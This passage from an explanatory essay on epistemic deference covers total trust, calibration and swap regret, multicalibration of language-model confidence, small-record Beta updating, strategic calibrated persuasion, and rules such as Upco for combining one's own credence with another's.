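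The usual repair, New Reflection, resembles Elga's treatment of a guru. You adopt the probabilities that the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert, so with Maya you would be at 90%. Dorst and colleagues accept that deference requires this but show that it isn't enough. In their counterexample, again put in terms of weather, you think rain and a dry day equally likely. The forecaster gives rain a 20% chance if it is going to rain and an 80% chance if it is going to be dry, so she always favors the wrong outcome. If she learned which forecast was hers, she could infer the weather with certainty, just as you could, so you satisfy New Reflection. But nobody would want her advice, because if she placed an even-odds bet on the weather for you, you would be sure to lose it.

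### Letting her decide

Dorst and colleagues draw on this failure to propose a better account. On their account, you defer to an expert when, for every decision, you would rather have it made with her probabilities than with the ones you have before you learn hers. The decision still serves your own goals, so whether you carry an umbrella depends on her probability of rain and on how much you mind getting wet.

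A modest forecaster can pass this test. Suppose you again think rain and a dry day equally likely. The forecaster gives rain a probability of 90% if it is going to rain and 20% if it is going to be dry. You wouldn't copy her, since on hearing 90% you would be certain of rain. But her probability is closer to the truth than your 50% in both cases, so you would prefer to use hers for any bet.

A theorem by Dorst and colleagues distinguishes her from the forecaster who is always misleading. It says that a modest expert's opinions must be a weighted average of what she would think if she were sure of being the expert and what the other possible experts think. The forecaster who says 90% would say 100% if she were sure, and the other possible forecast is 20%. Her 90% is an average of these, with seven eighths of the weight on 100%. The misleading forecaster says 20% when rain is coming, which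 can't be an average of the 100% she would say if she were sure and the other possible forecast of 80%.

They also state directly how your opinions have to be related to hers. For a single claim, the condition is

C(A | E(A) ≥ t) ≥ t

If you learn that her probability is at least 75%, for example, your credence should be at least 75%. Likewise, if you learn that her probability is at most some figure, your credence should be no higher than that figure. Total trust extends this from claims to quantities, such as the depth of rain or the payoff from a bet. Your estimate of a quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by your credences. You totally trust an expert if, for every quantity and every threshold t, learning that her estimate is at least t would leave yours at t or above.

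The extension to quantities is needed because someone can trust an expert about every claim and still not want her to choose a bet for them. Dorst and colleagues found an example by computer. I relabelled its three possibilities as rain, snow and a dry day. The bet pays $29 if it rains, but loses $3 if it snows and $13 if it stays dry.

| Whose probabilities | Rain | Snow | Dry | Expected payoff |
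|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yours | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −$0.26 |
| Hers if it will rain | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | $6.90 |
| Hers if it will snow | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | $0.30 |
| Hers if it will be dry | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | $0.60 |

For each claim about the weather and any threshold, if you learned that her probability was at least that high, yours would be too. But she would accept the bet in all three cases, while you expect to lose money on it. Total trust fails because you already know that her estimate of the payoff is at least $0.30, and your own is still −$0.26.

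Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when you prefer her probabilities to your own for every decision. An example shows why you wouldn't always prefer them without total trust. Suppose you would expect only 8 mm of rain tomorrow if you learned that a forecaster's estimate was at least 10 mm, so you don't totally trust her. Suppose also that her estimate is never between 9 and 10 mm. Someone offers a choice between $1 for each millimetre of rain and a fixed $9. She would choose the payment by the millimetre whenever her estimate was at least 10 mm, and you would then expect to get only $8. Otherwise she would choose the $9. You would therefore do better by taking the $9 without consulting her. It is harder to prove that total trust is enough for every decision.

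*Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* had already connected trusting someone on a particular question with expecting her to be more accurate about it than you are. Dorst and colleagues extend this to quantities. They show that you totally trust an expert about a quantity if and only if you expect her estimate to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable, roughly, if each person expects her own estimate to score better than any other particular estimate she could name. The Brier score meets this condition, as do many other measures, including some that penalise errors much more heavily in one part of the scale than in another.

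### Delegating a bet on rain without copying the forecast

Total trust can differ from copying even when the expert isn't modest, that is, when she has no doubts about her own opinions. This matters for ordinary forecasters, most of whom know what they have just forecast. Totally trusting such an expert about everything amounts to copying her, but nobody defers to a weather forecaster about everything. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) defines total trust separately for a single quantity and for all quantities. If you trust the forecaster only about rain, you may have good reason to use her probabilities without copying them.

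Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.40. You know that the forecaster will say 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%, and you have the following opinions about what she will say and whether it will then rain.

| Her forecast | Probability that she gives it | And it rains | And it stays dry | Your credence in rain on hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.70 |
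| 25% | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.35 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

You think she is a little overconfident. If she says 75%, your credence in rain rises only to 0.175/0.25, or 0.70, so you don't copy her. But if you learn only that she said at least 75%, your credence becomes (0.05 + 0.175)/0.30, or 0.75, because she may have said 100%, and you think she is always right when she says that. Similarly, if you learn only that she said at most 25%, your credence becomes 0.175/0.70, or 0.25. You also satisfy the condition at the other thresholds, so you totally trust her about rain.

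Now someone offers you a bet that pays $28 if it rains and costs you $72 if it doesn't. It is worth taking only for a person whose credence in rain is above 0.72. With a credence of 0.40, you would decline it and gain nothing. If you let the forecaster decide, she will accept when her probability is 100% or 75%. Before you know which forecast she has made, you expect this to bring you

0.225 × $28 − 0.075 × $72 = $0.90

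You should therefore delegate the bet to her. The same is true at other odds. Any bet on rain can be scaled so that you win 1 − b dollars if it rains and lose b dollars if it doesn't, where b is the credence above which the bet is worth taking.

| Value of b | Expected gain if you decide alone | Expected gain if she decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.40 − b | 0.40 − 0.80b |
| 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.40 − b | 0.225 − 0.30b |
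| 0.40 to 0.75 | 0 | 0.225 − 0.30b |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 | 0.05 − 0.05b |

The right-hand column is never lower than the middle one, so you have nothing to lose by delegating, whatever the odds.

You can do better still if you hear her forecast first and then decide for yourself. When she says 75%, your credence is 0.70, so you would expect to lose $2 on the $28 bet and would turn it down, although she would accept it. You would bet only if she said 100%, which gives an expected gain of 0.05 × $28, or $1.40. By comparison, her forecast is worth $0.90 to you, and your original credence is worth nothing.

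To get the $1.40, you need to know that her 75% means 70%. Many listeners don't know how a forecaster's numbers are off, and Roussos defends copying in their case. He grants that experts aren't perfectly calibrated, but argues that if we don't know in which direction they err, we should still expect to do better by deferring to them than by keeping our prior opinions. The rain example partly supports him, because a listener who trusts the forecaster this much but can't work out the correction does better to use her 75% than to stay at 0.40. Copying is then a reasonable substitute for a calculation the listener can't do, but that doesn't make 0.75 the credence the listener's evidence supports.

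Total trust doesn't turn into copying here, even though the forecaster is sure of her own opinions, because you can totally trust her about the rain without letting her decide on bets that also depend on her forecasts. Suppose the $28 bet is void unless she says 75%. When she says 75%, she expects to gain $3 from it, while you would expect to lose $2. You wouldn't let her decide on this bet, because its payoff depends on how her forecasts turn out as well as on the rain, and you think you are the better judge of how they turn out. Dorst and colleagues give a similar example, in which a listener moves only to 0.5 on hearing "60%" but to two thirds on hearing "at least 60%". They conjecture that for a question with any number of answers, totally trusting someone about it is equivalent to preferring her probabilities for every decision that depends only on the answer. They have proved only that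 the preference implies the trust. For a question with two answers, such as whether it will rain, the trust also implies the preference, because any such decision breaks down into bets like those in the table.

You can expect a forecaster to be more accurate than you and still have reason not to trust her this far. Suppose you thought rain only 60% likely when she says 75%, and left your other opinions about her forecasts unchanged. Your overall credence in rain would then be 0.375. You would expect her Brier score to be about 0.18, compared with 0.23 for your own credence, so you would still consider her more accurate by that measure. But if you let her decide on the $28 bet, you would now expect to lose $1.60. Whether you should let her decide therefore depends on how often it rains when she says 75%, which you would need her record to find out.

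## A forecaster with a good record: what calibration entitles a listener to

Suppose the forecaster only ever gives a 20% or 80% chance of rain, and it has rained on 20% of the days when she said 20% and 80% of the days when she said 80%. You know this record and nothing else about the weather. It seems obvious that you can take her numbers at face value, and a theorem about decisions makes this idea exact.

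Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and an 80% chance on the other half. You score 1 point if you carry an umbrella on a wet day or leave it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. If you carry it only when she says more than 50%, you are right 80% of the time with either forecast, so you average 0.80 points. If you always left it at home, you would average only 0.50.

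Your swap regret is the most you could have gained, on average, by replacing each action with another, making the same replacement every time you took that action. A forecaster is calibrated if and only if everyone who takes her probabilities at face value has zero swap regret, whatever they are deciding. This theorem goes back to work by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in the 1990s.

Calibration rules out regret. If it rains on exactly 80% of the days when she says 80%, the best action for someone with a credence of 0.8 also has the best average result over those days. The same holds for every other figure she uses, so a listener who acted on her figures could not have done better by consistently replacing one of them with another.

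Now suppose that it rains on only 60% of the days when she says 80%. This error wouldn't affect your decision to take an umbrella, because 60% is still above 50%. But a house painter who cancels work whenever rain is more than 70% likely would have done better to work on those days. Every error of this kind lowers your average score in the following task. You name a number between 0 and 1, and you score 1 minus the squared distance between your number and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry). If you trust the forecaster, you name her probability, p. If it rains on a fraction q of the days when she says p, you would have scored (q − p)² more on average by naming q. Averaged over all her forecasts, this gain is the calibration error in Siegert's formula, which is zero only for a calibrated forecaster.

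Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) state in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* that, for decisions in general, a listener's swap regret equals what she would gain by recalibrating the forecasts before acting on them. Recalibration doesn't change a calibrated forecaster's numbers, so a listener with no other information can copy them, which total trust alone would not allow.

An almost calibrated forecaster can be much less useful than a calibrated one. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, a forecaster says 50.01% on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. Moving every forecast by a hundredth of a percentage point, to 50%, would make her perfectly calibrated. But if you carried an umbrella whenever she put the chance of rain above 50%, you would be wrong every day. A more common measure of calibration error, the average gap between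 the stated probabilities and the frequencies, is about 50 percentage points here. Bairaktari and colleagues cite a proof that, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, swap regret is never more than twice this average gap. So a source's "small calibration error" is reassuring only if you know how it was measured.

How much calibration you need also depends on what you are deciding. In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) discuss a system in Wisconsin's public schools that predicts whether pupils will graduate on time. Its probabilities aren't calibrated, but pupils in its "high risk" category graduate less often than the others. The categories are enough for an official deciding which group to help first, but an official budgeting for the number of dropouts needs calibrated probabilities. Derr and colleagues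 conclude that there seems to be no single "right" definition of calibration.

### Two calibrated forecasters, one of them more useful

Having no swap regret means only that you couldn't have used the same reports better. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) gives an example of two perfectly calibrated predictors, which I have adapted to weather forecasting. Conditions make rain 30% likely on half of all days and 90% likely on the other half. One forecaster reports the day's probability, 30% or 90%. The other says 60% every day and is also calibrated, because it rains on 60% of all days.

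With the umbrella scoring, you would average 0.80 points if you listened to the first forecaster, with 0.7 on the drier days and 0.9 on the wetter ones. If you listened to the second, you would carry the umbrella every day and average 0.60. You would have no swap regret in either case. If the second forecaster is your only source, 60% is the right credence for you. You can't improve on it by reading her number differently, but you could by finding a forecaster with better resolution.

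Anyone who knows the overall frequency can be calibrated by stating it every time, as Ann did when she said 0.5 every day. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* when they assume that a calibrated predictor is always available. A chatbot that answers 70% of questions correctly could mark every answer "70% confident" and be perfectly calibrated. The ferry user would then learn how often the chatbot is right in general, but not whether its answer about winter Sundays was more likely to be right than usual.

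### Medical questions and the rest

A forecaster can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on the kind of question you are asking. For example, a chatbot may have marked 300 answers "80% confident" and got 240 of them right, without being right 80% of the time on questions like yours.

| Kind of question | Answers marked "80% confident" | True | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 100 | 60 | 60% |
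| Other | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| All | 300 | 240 | 80% |

If you ask the forecaster a medical question and it answers "80% confident", your credence should be about 0.6. Someone who acts on any advice that is more than 70% likely to be right would act if they took the 80% at face value, and they shouldn't. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers listeners who know only the stated figure, because you also know what you asked.

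A stricter standard called multicalibration addresses this problem. A source is multicalibrated with respect to a set of groups if it is calibrated within each of them, even where the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a predictor of false answers that is multicalibrated by topic. If medicine is one of the topics, the predictor's scores are trustworthy on average across medical questions. Because this is only an average, the source could still be too confident about children's doses and not confident enough about broken bones.

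Someone also has to decide in advance which groups of questions to check. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a method that looks for the groups itself. For each question, it subtracts the model's confidence from the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong). It then learns to place questions close together when their errors tend to go in the same direction, and estimates the local error by averaging over neighbouring questions. In an artificial test with one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated cluster, overall calibration looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true local errors.

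Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to 12 language models on four sets of questions, 48 combinations in all. For each combination, it found one region where the model was overconfident and one where it was underconfident. In 18 combinations, the error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region contained 41% of the test questions on average. The models were base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the results show that the problem exists but not how large it is in the chatbots people use.

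Ordinary recalibration doesn't solve the problem, because it looks only at the stated figure. In the table above, it would leave every 80% unchanged, since the overall frequency is already 80%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that two standard methods of this kind improved calibration overall but often made it worse on questions where it had been good. Corrections that depended on the region reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions.

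### When you have information the forecaster lacks

The chatbot also knows the topic of your question, but you may have evidence that the source has never seen, as in Elga's cloud-seeding case. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that even perfect calibration doesn't make a probability directly trustworthy for a listener in that position.

Suppose the forecaster has said 80% on 100 days, and it rained on 80 of them. On 20 of the 100 days you could see a clear sky to the west, and it rained on only 8 of those. It rained on 72 of the other 80. If she says 80% today and the western sky is clear, your probability of rain should be 40%, even though her 80% forecasts are well calibrated.

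Hullman and colleagues also describe the worst case. Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a certain disease. A model whose data have no bearing on the disease assigns every patient a 50% probability, which makes it calibrated. The doctor has a blood test that shows with certainty who has the disease. If she relies on the model's probability instead of the test, she goes from being right about every patient to being right about half of them.

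You could account for the clear sky by keeping a separate tally for it. This is harder with evidence like a patient's manner, which doctors may notice but be unable to describe in a form a model could use. Hullman and colleagues suggest that sorting cases by the human's own probability may then be more realistic. You would write down your credence in rain before hearing the forecast, and later check how often it rained when she said 80% and you had said 30%.

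*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) supports this with a proof that if an AI's confidence values are multicalibrated with respect to the decision-maker's confidence in her own predictions, they are "human-aligned", which allows her to be rational and make the best possible decisions. In data from four AI-assisted decision tasks, classifiers with human-aligned confidence values led to better decisions than classifiers without them. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that the best way of deciding can be learned more efficiently when alignment is perfect. Few listeners keep the records this requires, and a forecaster's or chatbot's public record can't supply them because it doesn't include what each listener thought beforehand.

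### Thirteen true reports out of twenty

Most records are also short. Suppose a source has given 20 claims a probability of 80%, and 13 of them were true. Simple recalibration would replace its next 80% with 65%. But 20 claims is a small sample, and you probably had some opinion of the source before you saw them.

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent such an opinion. It spreads your credence over the possible values of the source's long-run frequency, that is, the proportion of its "80%" reports that would prove true if it went on for ever. Beta(8, 2) treats your earlier opinion as worth ten reports, eight of them true, so you begin with a credence of 0.8 in the next report. To conditionalize on the record, you add the true reports to the first number and the false ones to the second. That gives Beta(21, 9), and your credence in the next "80%" report becomes

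(8 + 13) / (10 + 20) = 0.70

The result depends on how firm your opinion was. The table compares three listeners, one of whom has almost no opinion of the source and starts from Beta(1, 1).

| Opinion beforehand | Credence before the record | After 13 true reports out of 20 | After 130 out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Beta(80, 20) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

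Three reasonable people can therefore read the same "80%" differently after 20 reports, but they differ much less after 200. Someone who starts from Beta(80, 20) needs a reason to be so sure, such as a long record on similar questions.

The calculation assumes that each report is separate evidence about the source. Dorst (2023) gives an example in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* where this assumption fails. Someone will draw one coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins, then toss it ten times. You should be 60% confident of heads on each toss, but either all ten tosses will land heads or none will. Whichever coin is drawn, a record of these ten predictions would make you look badly miscalibrated. Similarly, if a forecaster's 20 reports all concerned seats in one election, a single misleading poll could have spoiled most of them, so they count as far fewer than 20 separate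 pieces of evidence.

Even when the reports are independent, you need many of them to distinguish a source whose "80%" means 80% from one whose "80%" means 70%. Thirteen true reports out of 20 are only three times as probable from the 70% source as from the 80% source. The table shows how often you would be wrong if you accepted the 80% only when more than three quarters of the reports were true.

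| Number of "80%" reports | Chance of rejecting a source that is right 80% of the time | Chance of accepting one that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37% | 24% |
| 100 | 13% | 11% |
| 200 | 5% | 5% |

You need about 200 reports at this one figure to keep the chance of each error down to 5%. A larger discrepancy takes fewer reports to detect, and about 55 are enough to distinguish 80% from 60%. For the chatbot that was right on only 60% of medical questions, you would need about 55 medical answers marked "80% confident". If a third of its questions are medical, you would need about 165 answers at that figure across all subjects. Dividing the questions further increases the number again, so a listener has to choose between a large record of loosely similar questions and a small record of closely similar ones.

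### Acting on rounded forecasts

A source that never states the same probability twice creates the difficulty Siegert warned of. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that this difficulty limits what any finite record can establish.

They imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, to any number of decimal places. You use each forecast as your answer in the task described earlier, where you lose the squared distance between the number you name and the outcome. Your true swap regret is zero because the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But no two forecasts are the same, so in hindsight you could have replaced each one with what actually happened and lost nothing. Since every forecast was at least one third away from the outcome, your regret measured on the record is at least 1/9 per forecast, however many forecasts you collect.

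It follows that no measure of calibration error can both set a limit on the regret of everyone who acts on the exact figures and shrink to zero as a calibrated source's record grows. The proof doesn't affect the forecaster who says only 20% or 80%, since each of her figures soon has a long record, but a listener can't assume that every source will use so few figures.

Bairaktari and colleagues avoid the problem by asking the listener to round the forecast at random. Suppose you work in tenths and hear 83%. You round it to 80% with probability 0.7 and to 90% with probability 0.3, which keeps the average at 83%, and then act as if the rounded figure were correct. The paper defines a measure of error for listeners who do this. If the measured error is α, their swap regret is at most 4α in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1.

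The error in estimating this measure from T forecasts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many forecasts, compared with eight times as many for the best earlier measures that covered every decision. Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that no measure of this kind can improve on that rate by more than a logarithmic factor. This suggests that a good record can justify a listener in treating 83% as "80% or a bit more", but that a decision that depends on the difference between 83% and 84% needs a far longer record.

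### A calibrated adviser who earns a commission

Nobody in these examples has had a reason to mislead the listener. Suppose that an adviser earns a commission on a savings plan that suits 30 of every 100 customers, and he can tell which ones. A customer gains $100 by buying the plan if it suits her and loses $100 if it doesn't. She will buy it if he tells her the chance that it suits her is at least 50%.

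If he told each customer what he knew, he would say "100%" to 30 and "0%" to the others, and he would sell 30 plans. If he gave everyone the average, 30%, he would sell none. Instead, he says "50%" to 60 customers, the 30 whom the plan suits and 30 whom it doesn't, and "0%" to the remaining 40. He sells 60 plans, and his record is perfectly calibrated, because the plan suits exactly half of those who hear "50%" and none of those who hear "0%".

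The 60 buyers gain $3,000 and lose $3,000 between them, so his advice is worth nothing to the customers as a group, whereas the full truth would have been worth $3,000. None of the customers has any swap regret. Those who bought the plan would have done equally well on average by refusing it. If he sold more than 60 plans, he would no longer be calibrated, because the plan would suit fewer than half of the people to whom he said "50%".

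The adviser's numbers separate customers to some extent, unlike those of the forecaster who always gives the average. Their resolution is 0.06. It would have been 0.21 if he had told customers everything he knew, but he withheld exactly the information that would have lost him sales.

Economists study such cases as Bayesian persuasion, using a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. A sender commits in advance to a policy for releasing information, and a receiver who knows the policy works out what each message implies. Feng and Tang point out that persuasion requires much less when the adviser is calibrated. He doesn't have to announce a policy, and the customer doesn't have to know how many people the plan suits or do any Bayesian reasoning. She only has to believe his numbers, and his record gives her good reason to believe them.

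Feng and Tang ask what an interested party would do if listeners tolerated a small calibration error. Suppose the adviser's customers accept an average gap of 5 percentage points between what he says and how often it is true. He can then say "50%" to 70 people, of whom the plan suits 30, or about 43%. He sells ten more plans, and the buyers now lose $1,000 in total. Feng and Tang prove that when the adviser's payoff depends only on how listeners respond to his numbers, his best strategy is to exaggerate high probabilities, understate low ones and stay perfectly calibrated in between. But they also construct a case in which the listener's payoff rises, up to a point, as the permitted error grows.

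An adviser doesn't need to know each customer's chances exactly to do this. Tang and colleagues design a method for a sender to learn from past data how to make predictions that serve her own aims while leaving her listeners with almost no swap regret. The aims needn't be selfish. In one example, a government agency forecasts growing conditions and would like farmers to plant a variety of crops. With a single listener, the sender does as well as one who knew all the relevant probabilities from the start and could choose from the same class of calibrated predictors.

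A customer who hears "50%" from the adviser should still have a credence of 0.5 if she knows nothing else. His record supports that number, but it doesn't show that he has told her all he knows. She could ask what the 50% is based on, or consult someone with different interests. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which is about how much a listener can still gain from a single misaligned sender, mentions work by Gentzkow and Kamenica on the conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Even under those conditions, the senders may not reveal everything they know.

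### Bad calibration without bad reasoning

A calibrated source can withhold what it knows, but can a miscalibrated one reason well? Psychologists have often inferred that it cannot. They ask people many questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities is larger, and find that people are right on perhaps only 60% of the answers they are 80% confident in. They conclude that people are overconfident, meaning more confident than their evidence justifies.

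Dorst argues that this conclusion needs further support. Georgie may be wrong about most of geography because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook, in which case she is misinformed but not irrational. Dorst accepts, though, that miscalibration is often evidence of overconfidence. Suppose you know only that Calvin was 80% confident in each of 50 answers, and you think his evidence is equally likely to have justified an average confidence of any whole percentage from 60% to 99%. If you then learn that 70% of the answers were right, your credence that his evidence justified an average confidence below 75% should rise from 37.5% to 78%.

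This inference depends on your having no information that Calvin lacked. But people who run these tests nearly always have some, because they know how many questions he got right overall. If the total was surprisingly low, the test was harder for him than he could have expected, and even well-founded answers would be right less often than usual. Suppose this leads you to expect that only 70% of his answers would be right if he should have been 80% confident. If you then learn that 70% were right, your credence that he should have been less than 75% confident ought to fall from 37.5% to 22%.

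Dorst illustrates the effect with a simulation. Bianca can tell exactly how biased a coin is towards heads. She predicts heads on series of coins whose biases range from 50% to 100%, and her confidence in each prediction equals the coin's bias. Across all the series, she is perfectly calibrated. But in series where only 60% of her predictions came true, her average confidence was 72.7%, and in series where 90% came true, it was 77%. A series goes badly partly because its coins are less biased, which she can see, and partly because of bad luck, which she can't. She therefore looks overconfident on hard series and underconfident on easy ones, although nobody could have judged the coins better.

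People show the same pattern. Dorst asked about 200 Americans to compare the populations of large US cities. On the hard questions, their average confidence was 75%, but they were right 45% of the time. On the easy ones, they were 85% confident and right 92% of the time. These gaps were larger than those of a perfectly rational Bianca, so the experiment doesn't show that people are fully rational. Two other models came close to the results. In one, people's confidence was right on average but varied a good deal at random. In the other, which Dorst thought of applying only after seeing the data, people judged their evidence correctly but the evidence was sometimes misleading.

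A listener doesn't usually need to decide whether the source was irrational. If only 60% of Georgie's "80%" answers have been right, you should lower her next "80%", whether she is careless or has a bad textbook. Dorst agrees that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong someone's past judgments were, and therefore to doing better in future. But the cause affects how long your correction stays valid. If the textbook was the problem and Georgie replaces it, her old record may make you trust her too little, whereas a habit of exaggerating would probably persist.

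How the record was selected also matters. If you saw only Bianca's bad series, you would take about 13 percentage points off her forecasts, and your credences for her next series would be too low. A prior such as Beta(8, 2) reduces this error, because with it you treat part of a poor short record as bad luck. But it can't correct for a record compiled from the questions the source got wrong.

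## Two doctors and a dose: combining another's probability with your own

A doctor works out what dose of a drug to give a patient. She knows she sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes, so she settles on a credence of 0.97 that her answer is right. She then asks an equally qualified colleague to work out the dose independently. The colleague arrives at the same dose, makes a similar allowance for mistakes, and says she is 96% confident of it. Easwaran and colleagues take this case from the philosopher David Christensen.

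If the doctor adopts her colleague's credence, hers falls to 0.96. If she averages their two credences, it falls to 0.965. Either way, she loses confidence because a competent person has agreed with her. Christensen thinks she should gain confidence, and Easwaran and colleagues agree. She was unsure only because she might have made a mistake, and it is much less likely that two people working separately both made mistakes and still arrived at the same dose.

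Easwaran and colleagues call it "synergy" when a listener's new credence lies outside the range of the credences she is combining. Averaging never produces synergy, because an average always lies within that range. The result of averaging also depends on the order in which she meets people. If she starts at 0.3 and averages with a friend at 0.5, then with a friend at 0.8, she ends at 0.6. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends at 0.525.

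Their alternative is Upco ("updating on the credences of others"), the odds-multiplying rule from Jäger and Shackel's model. The doctor's odds are 97 to 3 and her colleague's are 24 to 1. The product is 776 to 1, a credence of 0.9987 (the paper prints .998). In terms of probabilities, if your credence is p and your colleague's is q, Upco gives

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

With Upco, the order in which you meet people makes no difference.

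### Where the multiplication comes from

By Bayes' theorem, as in the ferry example, you multiply your odds by the likelihood ratio of your colleague's report. Upco follows if this ratio equals her odds, q/(1 − q). Easwaran and colleagues describe simple likelihoods that meet this condition. Suppose she rounds her credence to the nearest tenth. If the dose is right, you think she will say 10% with probability 1/55, 20% with probability 2/55, and so on up to 10/55 for 100%. If the dose is wrong, the probabilities are reversed, from 10/55 for 0% down to 1/55 for 90%. When she says 80%, the ratio is 8/55 divided by 2/55, or 4, which equals her odds.

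Other likelihoods can give the same ratio. You might think she is cautious and usually says something close to 50%. Hearing 80% would then surprise you more, but the ratio would still be 4 if her caution made that answer less likely by the same factor whether or not the dose was right.

The assumption is easier to judge in terms of calibration. Suppose that your colleague is calibrated and that a fraction b of all the claims she assesses are true. It follows from Bayes' theorem that the likelihood ratio for her report is

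q/(1 − q) ÷ b/(1 − b)

or her odds divided by the odds for an average claim. This equals her own odds only if b is one half. Upco therefore suits a calibrated colleague and a question on which neither answer was more likely at the outset. It also requires that, once you know whether the dose is right, your own evidence gives you no further clue to what she will say.

The rule is much older than its name. Easwaran and colleagues trace it to an article on testimony that George Boole published in 1857. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Peter Morris proved a version for an expert who gives probabilities for the possible values of a continuous quantity, such as a dose in milligrams. If the expert is calibrated, you should multiply her probabilities by your own and renormalize. This is compatible with the advice to copy a calibrated forecaster when you have no other information. If you have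 no information about an evenly balanced question, your odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying by them leaves the forecaster's number unchanged.

### Four answers to 60% and 80%

Suppose instead that both doctors are less sure. You are 60% confident that the dose is right, and your colleague is 80% confident. Copying her gives 0.8, and averaging gives 0.7. Upco multiplies your odds of 1.5 by her odds of 4 to get odds of 6, a probability of 0.857. A version of Upco that corrects for a shared starting point of 0.7 gives 0.72. Each answer is correct for some relation between your evidence and hers.

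| How the two opinions arose | Correct credence | Rule that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| She has all your evidence and more | 0.80 | Copying |
| You interpret the same evidence in opposite ways | 0.70 | Averaging |
| You have separate evidence and both started at 0.5 | 0.857 | Upco |
| You have separate evidence and both started at 0.7 | 0.72 | Upco, divided by the shared prior |

You should adopt her new probability if, for example, the two of you discussed the case and agreed on 60%, and she then ran another test while you went home. In that case she is a database expert in Hall's sense, and multiplying the odds would count your evidence twice.

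Upco is correct if neither of you had reason to favour the dose beforehand and you then ran different tests. Your result was 1.5 times as probable if the dose was right as if it was wrong, and hers was 4 times as probable. Someone who saw both results would have odds of 6 to 1 that the dose was right.

For the 0.72, suppose that a computer program suggested the dose and you both know that 70% of its suggestions are right. You both start with odds of 7 to 3. Your test then lowers your credence to 0.6, and hers raises her credence to 0.8. Multiplying your odds by hers would count the program's record twice, so you divide the product by 7/3 and get odds of about 2.57, or a probability of 0.72. This is only slightly above 0.7 because your test is almost as strong evidence against the dose as hers is for it.

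Easwaran and colleagues cover these cases with the idea of a break-even point, the report that would leave your credence unchanged:

new odds = your odds × her odds ÷ odds at the break-even point

The break-even point is 0.5 for plain Upco, your own credence if you adopt the other person's probability, and the shared prior if you both started from one. You can also adjust it to correct for bias. If a basketball fan tends to be too hopeful about her team, you might set it at 0.6, so that only a stated probability above 0.6 would raise your confidence that the team will win.

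Averaging has no fixed break-even point. This example, adapted from one about meteorologists by Easwaran and colleagues, shows when it works. You and your colleague read the same laboratory report, which makes the dose either 50% or 90% likely to be right, depending on which interpretation is correct. You are 75% confident in the 50% interpretation, so your credence in the dose is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.6. She is 75% confident in the 90% interpretation, so hers is 0.8. Her number is evidence about how to interpret the report, so you should apply Upco to the two interpretations instead of to the dose. Your odds of 3 to 1 and hers of 1 to 3 cancel out, so each interpretation gets a credence of one half. Your credence in the dose becomes 0.7, the average of 0.6 and 0.8.

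But averaging works here only because the two of you favour opposite interpretations equally strongly. If you had both said 80%, the odds for the 90% interpretation would become 9 to 1, and your credence in the dose should rise to 0.86. Averaging would leave it at 0.8, even though a second reading helps protect against misreading the report. Applying Upco directly to the dose would give 0.94, which is higher than either interpretation supports.

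Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, put averaging on a more general footing. They consider a listener who can specify only the average report she expects, and who wants a formula that meets a certain consistency condition. For one adviser, the formula is

new credence = p + λ(q − μ)

where μ is the report you expected on average and λ measures how closely her reports track the truth. If you expected her to say 60%, a λ of 0.5 gives 0.7, the simple average. A λ of 1 would make you copy her, and a λ of 0 would make you ignore her. Genest and Schervish also derive a product formula for experts whose opinions are independent of one another once you know whether the claim is true. Averaging and multiplying can therefore both be Bayesian, and the choice between them depends on what you know about your advisers.

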